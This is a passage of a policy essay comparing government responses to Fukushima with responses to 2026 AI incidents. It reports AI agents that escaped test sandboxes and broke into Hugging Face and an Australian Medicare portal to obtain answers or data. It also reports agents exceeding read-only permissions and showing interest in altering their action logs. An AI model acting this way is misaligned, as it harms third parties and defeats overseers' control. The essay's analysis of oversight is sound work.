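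In several countries, the accident strengthened a policy that already had powerful supporters, and this explains their responses better than any of the single explanations. Germany had a phase-out plan that had been out of force for only months, along with renewable energy targets and years of studies on how to manage without reactors. China's government had already been advised to slow down and prefer newer designs. Britain's government had a programme for new reactors and no serious rival plan. Bratt similarly concluded that Fukushima mostly reinforced existing political and economic conditions.

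The theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards, because most countries have several existing plans and a historian can always pick out the one that was adopted. Sweden had an old phase-out policy available and did not use it. A prepared policy still needs someone in power who wants it or who, like Merkel in Germany, fears losing office without it.

### Some of the exits did not last

Six governments decided or planned to give up nuclear power after Fukushima, or had voters who refused to let them return to it. Most have since softened or reversed their position.

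| Country | Position after Fukushima | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Close every reactor by the end of 2022 | The last three closed in April 2023 |
| Switzerland | Build no replacements | Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new plants, but voters will decide |
| Italy | No return to nuclear power | Parliament passed a law in September 2026 that prepares for one |
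| Belgium | Close all seven reactors by 2025, if other supplies were sufficient | Five closed, two got ten more years, and parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025 |
| Taiwan | Retire reactors at the age of 40 | The last one closed in May 2025, and a referendum on restarting it failed that August because too few people voted for it |
| Japan | Use no nuclear power by the end of the 2030s | A new government dropped the goal, and 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024 |

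Belgium and Japan had left themselves room to change course. The Belgian government said in 2011 that it would close the reactors only if it could find enough electricity elsewhere at a reasonable price. Japan's cabinet never fully approved the zero-nuclear strategy announced in September 2012, and the party behind it was voted out that December.

The Swiss decision is still open. Parliament voted on 18 June 2026 to allow new nuclear plants again, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). It was responding to "Stop the Blackout", a popular initiative backed by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and business representatives. Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures to keep the ban, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026), and Switzerland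 will vote on the question on 28 February 2027. The Greens, the Social Democrats, the Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre Party want to keep the ban, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

Italy's Senate gave final approval to its nuclear power law on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law does not authorise any reactors or choose sites. The government has 12 months to write the detailed rules, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The government is mainly interested in small modular reactors, which supporters expect to be quicker to build than large ones. *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026) reports that ministers justify the change by citing rising electricity demand, climate targets and the energy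 insecurity that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Italy has planned a return to nuclear power before. In 2009 its economic development minister said that a gas dispute between Russia and Ukraine had shown Italians why they needed nuclear power, but Fukushima ended the plan two years later. Focusing events can therefore push a country toward nuclear power or away from it. But repealing a ban is much easier than replacing closed reactors, and Italy's last ones stopped decades ago.

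South Korea turned against nuclear power several years after Fukushima, then returned to it. Its government kept its nuclear policy in 2011, so a survey in 2012 would have counted it among the countries that carried on. But in 2012 it emerged that staff at the Kori plant had covered up a loss of power, and there was a corruption scandal in the industry. A popular disaster film about a reactor accident came out in 2016. All seven candidates in the 2017 presidential election agreed to phase out nuclear power, according to Gordon, and the winner, Moon Jae-in, cancelled plans for new reactors. His successor, elected in 2022, reversed the policy.

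## Was the return really to business as usual?

Most countries with nuclear power kept their policies after Fukushima, but a country can keep its policy and still build far fewer reactors. Business as usual would mean that companies started new reactors as often as before, at a similar cost and to similar designs, and that regulators let the new safety rules lapse. By those tests, most existing reactors went back to normal quickly, but new construction did not. China took 14 years to return to starting nine reactors in a year, and it stopped approving its previous main design.

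### Construction starts fell mostly in China

The IAEA dates the start of construction from the first major pour of concrete. By its count, builders worldwide started building 12 reactors in 2009 and 16 in 2010, but only four in 2011. Construction starts rose to ten in 2013, fell to two in 2014, and held at five a year from 2017 to 2020. The table shows the average number of starts per year.

| Years | World | China | Everywhere else |
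|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 2011–2020 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 2021–2024 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The Chinese figure for 2011–2020 is an estimate. China had about 41 reactors running or under construction in March 2011, and IAEA records imply that it had 63 at the end of 2020, so it started building about 22 in between. Sources also differ slightly on the number of starts worldwide in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives ten, the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) gives 11, and the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey, gives 12, according to Green's *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (2026). All three put nine of the starts in China.

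The average number of reactor construction starts per year worldwide fell by 8.5 after 2010, and China accounts for about 85% of that fall. Nuclear Engineering International attributed most of the 2011 drop to Fukushima. That is plausible, since China started building ten reactors in 2010 and none in 2011, the year it froze approvals.

Builders started an unusually large number of reactors in 2009 and 2010, the two years before Fukushima. From 2001 to 2005, they started only 13 worldwide, or 2.6 a year. In the decade after Fukushima, they started reactors at twice that rate, though far more slowly than in 2009 and 2010.

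### China's target for 2020

China's plans for 2020 are a good test of how much the accident cost, because there are figures from before and after it.

| Figure for 2020 | Nuclear capacity |
|---|---|
| Official target set in 2007 | 40 GW |
| Later projections, before the accident | 70–80 GW |
| Ceiling that the State Council's research office advised in January 2011 | 70 GW |
| Official target set in October 2012 | 58 GW |
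| Capacity reached | About 51 GW |

The NEA describes 80 GW as the target before Fukushima, but the World Nuclear Association treats it as the top of a range of projections. The difference matters because expectations fell after the accident even though the official target rose.

The IAEA puts China's net nuclear capacity at the end of 2020 at 47.5 GW, which excludes the electricity that plants use themselves. Chinese targets normally refer to gross capacity, which is about 7% higher for the country's present fleet, so the comparable figure is about 51 GW. China was therefore 19 to 29 GW below the earlier projections.

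The freeze came when newly started reactors could still have been finished in time to count toward the 2020 figure. Chinese reactors that joined the grid between 2016 and 2020 took a median of 68 months to build, so builders typically had to start a reactor by about April 2015 to finish it by the end of 2020. The 19-month freeze and the following 28 months without new approvals both fell before that date.

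As a rough estimate, a 19-month freeze at 9.5 starts a year would mean 15 fewer reactors, or about 17 GW at the average size of those then under construction. But the pace might have slowed anyway, because the research office had already advised the government to limit the CPR-1000, the design that China was building in bulk. At six starts a year, the loss would be about 11 GW. The freeze alone could therefore explain between just over a third and nearly nine-tenths of the gap, depending on the assumed pace and the projection used.

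The next 28 months could easily explain the rest. At the old pace, builders would have started another 22 reactors in that time, but they started only about seven in the whole period from the accident to the end of 2014. It is harder to say how much of this second delay Fukushima caused. The government could approve reactors again, but had decided to approve only a few each year, all of newer designs.

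Trouble with those designs is the main rival explanation. The NEA reported in 2017 that China would miss its 58 GW target partly because construction of its first AP1000s had fallen behind. But China finished all four in 2018, so they count towards the 2020 total. Their lateness mattered mainly because it held up the reactors that might have followed. According to the IAEA's list, construction of another reactor of that design did not begin until June 2022.

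### Why approvals stopped again from 2016 to 2018

China approved new reactors in 2015, and its 2016 five-year plan called for six to eight approvals a year. Yet the State Council approved none from 2016 to 2018, a second lull that could have several causes.

The timing of the second lull best fits the slow arrival of new designs. After Fukushima the government would approve only Generation III reactors, but it had none in operation until 2018. Approvals resumed in 2019, once the first AP1000s were running. China had also begun building its first Hualong Ones in 2015, but those were demonstration projects, so the government had good reason to see how they went before ordering more. If this explanation is right, Fukushima contributed to the second lull too.

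Weaker demand for electricity may also have played a part. In November 2016 the government announced it would cancel or postpone about 150 GW of coal projects, which suggests that companies had planned more power stations than the country needed. But air pollution was another reason to build fewer coal plants, and concern about it should have helped nuclear power.

Money is a weaker explanation. In 2013 the planning agency set a price of 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity from new reactors, which many people thought too low to be profitable. Coal power was cheaper, with a basic cost of about 0.3 yuan. But China kept building wind power, which cost 0.49 to 0.61 yuan, and solar power, which cost at least 0.9.

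Some observers thought the lull marked the end of rapid building in China. Mycle Schneider, lead author of the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, told reporters in 2017, "This may be the end of the Chinese exception" (Dawn, 2017). He blamed Fukushima and rising costs for the worldwide decline in new projects. But China began building 22 reactors between 2021 and 2024, and nine more in 2025.

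### Costs, gas and demand

Safer reactors cost more. The NEA reported that China's new requirements could add 10–20% to the capital cost of each reactor. A Chinese government institute assumed in 2018 that large plants cost about $3,000 per kilowatt, or $3 billion for a 1 GW reactor. If that price already included the new requirements, they added roughly $300 million to $500 million, which is more than the European Commission's highest estimate for upgrading an existing reactor.

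In Western countries, late and over-budget construction probably discouraged new projects more than post-accident safety rules did. Worldwide, the median construction time rose from 68 months for reactors connected to the grid between 2011 and 2015 to 102 months for those connected between 2021 and 2024. In China it rose only from 67 to 80 months. At Flamanville 3 in France, an extreme case, builders poured the first concrete in December 2007, more than three years before Fukushima, and connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024.

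A briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2012), already described nuclear power as an increasingly unattractive investment because of long lead times, delays, cost overruns and safety concerns. It also noted that wind and solar power were rapidly gaining market share. The briefing drew on an earlier edition of Schneider's survey.

The NEA found that the main problem in the United States was cheap natural gas. The American fleet shrank from 104 reactors in 2010 to 94 in 2020, although the NRC's post-Fukushima review did not close any. Weak electricity demand and the financial crisis also held back investment in many rich countries. The NEA thought concern over who would pay for an accident was holding back investment in imported reactors in India. Local protests delayed the Kudankulam plant, but the NEA attributed less than half of the delay to them.

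These causes can't be fully separated from the accident. The NEA attributes the delays to China's AP1000 reactors to both difficulty in obtaining equipment and tough new safety checks. Safety concerns can also make lenders more cautious, which raises the cost of a project even if its design stays the same.

### Which changes lasted

The change in Chinese reactor designs has lasted. At the end of 2024 China had 28 reactors under construction, according to the IAEA's list.

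| Design | Number under construction |
|---|---|
| Hualong One | 13 |
| Chinese version of the AP1000 | 8 |
| Russian VVER-1200 | 4 |
| Fast reactors | 2 |
| Small modular reactor | 1 |

None was a CPR-1000. The Hualong One has a double containment building and, like the AP1000, some safety systems that work without powered pumps, so it is better suited to a blackout like the one that disabled Fukushima. China would probably have moved to newer designs eventually, since it was already building AP1000s in 2011, but the accident made the change faster and more complete. The five-year plan published in March 2026 still names Generation III reactors as the country's main technology.

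The record on rules is more mixed. European regulators still review one another's plants, and China still approves new ones only on the coast, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final rule on emergency equipment was weaker than its proposed rule.

### Attempts to isolate the accident's effect

Nobody can observe how many reactors the world would have built without Fukushima, so analysts have mostly compared forecasts from before and after it. In its annual report of August 2012, the IAEA said the accident had slowed the growth of nuclear power without reversing it. Power Magazine reported that the agency's projection for world nuclear capacity in 2030 was 7–8% lower than its projection from before the accident.

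The "Red Book" projections for 2035 fell further between the 2009 and 2016 editions, by 13% in the high case and 18% in the low case, but the NEA blamed economic conditions more than the accident. The IAEA's smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of Fukushima, because other causes had less time to change the forecasts, but it may leave out the effects of decisions that governments had not yet made.

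Both methods are poor at detecting delays. The NEA found that projections for China up to 2035 did not change between the 2009 and 2014 editions and rose in 2016, and it concluded that the accident had a limited impact on China's long-term plans. Yet in those years Chinese construction starts fell by more than three-quarters from their 2009–2010 pace. A forecast for 2035 can stay the same if forecasters expect a country to catch up later, so the NEA's comparison is better at detecting abandoned plans than postponed ones.

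The NEA and Nuclear Engineering International disagree largely because the magazine was explaining a sudden fall in construction in one year, while the NEA was asking whether countries had changed their plans for the next two decades. Schneider's survey gives more weight to costs and competition, and its predictions for China were too pessimistic. None of these sources uses a statistical model to separate the effect of the accident from the effects of the recession or the price of gas, so any precise figure for Fukushima's effect would be a guess.

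### Record output, thanks to China

Owners permanently closed 13 reactors in 2011, and Power Magazine attributed 12 of those closures to the Fukushima accident, four at the plant itself and eight in Germany. World nuclear output fell from 2,630 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 to 2,441 TWh in 2015. Japan's output fell by 276 TWh, more than the worldwide decline, so the rest of the world generated more nuclear electricity in 2015 than in 2010.

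World nuclear output reached a record 2,702 TWh in 2025, 35 TWh more than in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association. bne IntelliNews (2026) reports that China generated 448 TWh, about 31 TWh more than the IAEA recorded for the previous year. The IEA puts world output higher, at 2,850 TWh, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026). The IEA also says that restarted reactors in Japan and higher output in France contributed to the record.

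Those gains did not outweigh losses elsewhere. Green, a critic of nuclear power, points out that output outside China fell by 0.2% in 2025 and was 14% below its 2006 level. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has halved since the mid-1990s, to about 9%, because total generation has grown much faster.

New construction depends even more on a few countries. By July 2026, 73 reactors were under construction worldwide, the most since 1987, and 37 of them were in China. According to the IEA, 94% of the reactors that started construction over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. The industry as a whole has recovered from its low point, but companies in the United States and Western Europe have built little of the new capacity.

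### A delay in China, safer continuation elsewhere

On 1 October 2026 China had 64 operable reactors with a gross capacity of 68.5 GW, according to the World Nuclear Association's *China* (2026). This was just short of the 70 GW once projected for 2020, which put China about six years behind. That is roughly the delay one would expect from two periods without new approvals, the first lasting nearly four years and the second three.

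Construction has since sped up. Work began on 5.0 GW of new capacity in 2022 and 10.2 GW in 2025, and the government approved more than 12 GW in each year from 2022 to 2025. This looks like a long delay rather than a permanent slowdown.

China's longer-term ambitions for nuclear power have shrunk, however. Before the accident, projections of capacity in 2030 reached 200 GW. In 2015 the China Nuclear Energy Association expected 160 GW, and in 2022 it expected only 110 GW, which is now the official goal. Fukushima probably contributed to the first cut, but it is a poor explanation for the second, which came four to eleven years after the accident. Wind and solar power had grown enormously by then. In 2023 China generated twice as much electricity from wind as from nuclear power, and a third more from solar than from nuclear.

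Europe and the United States had much less new construction for the reviews to delay, so the reviews mainly added backup power, pumps and other protection to reactors that governments had already decided to keep. Those plants are better prepared for a long blackout than they were in 2011. China upgraded its existing plants and also delayed new construction, and during the delay it built fewer reactors of an older design.

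## How have governments reacted so far to AI incidents that began abroad?

In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The European Union, Britain and Australia have responded to this and similar incidents with questions, new test procedures and plans for new laws, but none has suspended AI development. Governments have acted faster against foreign chatbots that misused personal data or produced sexual images of real people. They blocked several between 2023 and 2026 and allowed them back within weeks, once the companies had made changes.

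### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked its servers, and five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls this the first publicly known case of its kind.

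OpenAI had been testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. It had recently released one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the other, which was more capable. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards and was running them in a "sandbox", an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Without being told to, the agents left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers instead of solving a test problem themselves.

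The damage was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and Hugging Face then cancelled the credentials. But OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened until Hugging Face described the attack publicly, about a week after it took place. The models also hacked other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*. OpenAI's rival Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that several of its Claude models had broken into three organisations, in some cases as early as April.

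Some people doubted the story. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) mentions a few cynics who accused OpenAI of raising a false alarm. Jake Williams, a security researcher quoted in Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to secure its laboratory. On 26 August, two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation, which found that at least a fifth of the agents had shown interest in altering the records of their actions. By then, foreign governments had been dealing with the incident for five weeks, relying largely on what the companies told them.

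### The EU asks for documents

The European Commission made no public comment at first, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained of Europe's "silence". On 31 July, officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before going public, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

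Two days later the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of the most advanced models. It can now demand information from them and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. This was not a reaction to the break-in. The European Commission explains that the law had already scheduled enforcement to begin a year after developers had to start complying. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was also hiring 38 more people, which it had probably planned before July too.

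The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). This is the closest any government has come to starting a stress test, because the Commission questioned much of an industry shortly after accidents at a few companies. But the questions also covered copyright, according to Nemko Digital, so this was partly routine enforcement.

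In September the Commission learned of an earlier incident, in May, on a German website that software developers write together. Thousands of OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the site had got around its restrictions and posted about 18,000 messages. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that it had received a report from OpenAI and was "monitoring the situation closely", a weaker response than the title of the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) suggests.

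The European Commission's inquiry became more specific in October. On the 9th, it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models that escape control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the Commission was asking developers whether they ran their models in environments the models could not escape. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The August requests had skipped some developers already in close contact with the Commission, possibly including these two.

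It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same question. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies may still have broken the law by failing to assess the risks of their internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. On the record, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

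European nuclear operators finished assessing their plants within eight months of the tsunami. By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still reading replies and had not decided whether to open a case.

### Britain changes its own tests

Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI, gave the first official British reaction, saying that the breach carried "material national security risks". Information Matters complained in its newsletter, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*, that no regulator had responded. The government had also just abolished its technology department.

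Then the UK government found the same problem in its own tests. On 4 August its AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities, said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. The institute changed its test procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). This was the clearest example of a foreign government checking and correcting its own work, but the change applied only to the government's tests, not to those that companies run themselves.

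On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from AI developers were enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), requested an answer by 18 September. On 7 September Narayan told parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that agents had repeatedly taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". He cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also said Britain should seize the opportunity AI offered.

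Over the autumn, Narayan spoke more about defence. In late September he called on countries to "harden and build defenses", as Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. He returned to the subject in a London speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said a breach of Britain's own cyber defences was likely, "if not inevitable", and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The blog post *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes both remarks from the Guardian. His advice about releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during an internal test and one of the two models was still unreleased.

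### China comments but does not act

China's government appears to have made no official statement about the Hugging Face incident, and there is no sign that it ordered checks or suspended any AI work. Chinese media did cover the incident. On 29 August a newspaper published by the science ministry reported on the two investigations in strong but technical language, and mentioned no policy measures. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, concludes that the government understands the threat but does not yet feel it is urgent.

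Other Chinese coverage was more patriotic. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the attack because American models refused to process the details. The news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". Hugging Face's head of machine learning also said the model had helped contain the attack, but ChinaTalk thinks staff used it mostly to investigate afterwards. On 30 August a commentary channel of the state broadcaster accused Anthropic of using safety as a cover for commercial competition, and wanted a definition of AI safety that both countries could accept.

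Some Chinese experts responded with practical proposals that would let Chinese companies keep developing agents. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, wanted strict limits on what agents can access and a way to cut them off as soon as they behave abnormally. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, recommended using AI to defend against AI.

This inaction is only weak evidence that China's government has become less cautious since 2011, when it froze reactor approvals. The Hugging Face attack did little damage and fitted a story about reckless American companies. The agents were also not developed in China, whereas in 2011 China had its own reactors to worry about.

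### Australia, where the harm crossed a border

Australia had a more direct reason to respond, because an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system there. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

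The Australian government did not find out about the breach for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

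The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. By late September it was considering whether to require AI companies to report breaches (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). In early October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

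On 10 November the Australian government announced that it plans to pass a law in 2027 and create a regulator for AI safety, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. One was to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

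These plans go further than anything the EU or Britain has announced in response to the incidents. But they do not suspend OpenAI's products in Australia, and most of them depend on a law that parliament has not yet passed. Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but conceded that its direct effects were minor. Several Australian experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. When reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly.

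The Australian government has not published the full review, apparently for security reasons. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Nuclear regulators gave similar reassurances in 2011, but outsiders have less chance to check this one.

That October, officials took several of the government's own websites offline for urgent repairs after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

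### Foreign chatbots that governments blocked

Governments have been more willing to stop a foreign AI product when it broke a domestic law that an existing regulator could enforce. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a software fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

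OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to refuse the use of their data for training, and an age check. The authority let ChatGPT return on 28 April, four weeks after the block began, although OpenAI still had to introduce a stronger system for verifying age.

South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder approach to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. On its advice, DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean app stores on 15 February 2025, but people who already had the app could keep using it. In that respect the withdrawal was like China's approval freeze. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The app returned on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for South Korean users.

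In January 2026 several governments acted against Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines followed. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after Musk's social network X, which hosts Grok, added safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February after receiving written commitments, and warned that it could block Grok again. Regulators in Britain and the EU left Grok available while they investigated the same images.

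In June 2026, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic, the United States imposed export controls on Fable and on Mythos, the version without those safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone worldwide, including its own staff. According to Kahn and Forlini, the government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for rating such workarounds.

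All of these stops affected people's access to a finished product, and none of the governments ordered a company to stop training models. The companies could meet most of the demands by changing software or policies, which is much faster than making physical upgrades to a nuclear plant.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI itself made the only pauses in frontier AI development during these months, apparently without a government order. Shortly before the Hugging Face disclosure, it revealed that it had paused work with an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted on the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

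The next pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the changes OpenAI had made. Its frontier models no longer have live internet access during training, and its strongest models constantly test whether the barriers hold. If staff order a halt, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

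OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now reviews a model before moving it from research to internal use, and again before releasing it to the public.

This is review-and-resume on a much smaller scale. OpenAI did most of the regulator's job, deciding what to stop, what to fix and when to restart. European nuclear operators also assessed themselves first, but others then checked their work. OpenAI's pause did not bind its competitors, so it would have lost more ground to them by pausing longer. The changes are still substantial, and they address the same weakness that had exposed Hugging Face, which was that models could reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test.

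### What stopped, and for how long

The table leaves out the Philippines' brief block on Grok and OpenAI's pause of a single model in July.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Use of personal data, no age check | The service in Italy | 4 weeks | Privacy notice, right to refuse, age check |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Data sent abroad without consent | New downloads | 10 weeks | Revised privacy policy |
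| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Sexual images of real people | Access to Grok | 12 days | New safeguards |
| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | Sexual images of real people | Access to Grok | 3 weeks | Written commitments |
| United States and Anthropic, June 2026 | A way around a model's safeguards | Two models, worldwide | 2 weeks | Stronger safeguards, a shared rating scale |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Probably the summer's escapes | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | Set by OpenAI |
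| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model's access to the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Set by OpenAI |
| EU, Britain and China after Hugging Face | A break-in by American models | No AI work | – | – |
| Australia after the Medicare breach | A break-in to a government portal | No AI work | – | – |

The severity of an incident does not explain which governments restricted an AI service. An AI agent breaking into a government's computers is arguably more alarming than an inadequate privacy notice, yet Italy blocked ChatGPT and Australia did not. In Italy and South Korea, a law clearly applied and the company could fix the problem. In Australia, blocking a chatbot would have done little about agents that OpenAI was running inside its own laboratory in another country.

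None of these events was a disaster. Nobody is known to have died in the break-ins, the victims repaired their systems quickly, and no vital service collapsed. The reactions of 2026 are therefore evidence of how governments treat a near miss, and may be a poor guide to how they would respond to mass deaths.

Governments also learned about these incidents late, and mostly from the companies. Fukushima was on television while the reactors were still overheating, which put leaders under pressure to act within days. Australia's prime minister heard about the Medicare breach three months after it happened. An order to stop work could still have prevented a repeat, but there was no visible emergency for it to end.

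### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security went beyond individual incidents. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, where companies develop most frontier models, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

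The promise to share alerts addresses a real failure, since Australia waited months to hear about its own breach. But OpenAI might have argued that a breach with minor effects was not serious enough to report, so the promise's effect depends largely on how the signatories interpret "serious".

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel them. After Fukushima, the IAEA's member states endorsed a nuclear safety action plan in about six months, but they already had an agency to draft it and decades of shared safety standards.

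## What would a Fukushima-style review stop in AI, and who could order it?

A freeze like the 19-month one China began in 2011 would leave today's AI services running and delay only new models. But a delay that long would matter far more in AI than in nuclear power, because companies replace models within months and reactors take years to build. No government has a law designed for such a freeze, although the EU can take a model off its market and China can stop registering new services. The United States has no licensing system for AI.

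### Reactors and models

China's State Council treated nuclear projects differently according to how far along they were. The table applies the same categories to frontier AI.

| Nuclear power in China, 2011 | Closest equivalent in AI | Effect of a similar freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Running reactors | Models already in use | They stay on while inspectors check them |
| Reactors under construction | Models in training | Training continues unless it falls short of safety standards |
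| Approved reactors not yet under construction | Planned training runs with chips and data ready | They wait |
| New approvals | The next generation of models | They wait until the government adopts new safety rules |

Under such a freeze, people could keep using chatbots and coding agents, and companies would keep their current income. But unlike a running reactor, a running model helps developers design the next one. The research group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Developers could therefore use their existing models to work out better training methods during the freeze.

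Anthropic recently delayed pre-training its next model, the early stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. China's freeze, by contrast, held up new reactors for its full 19 months or longer.

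The table also has no row for models that a company has finished but not released. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Both were already trained, so a ban on new training would not have prevented the attack. China's 2011 order sent inspectors to all existing plants, and an AI version would have to include unreleased models.

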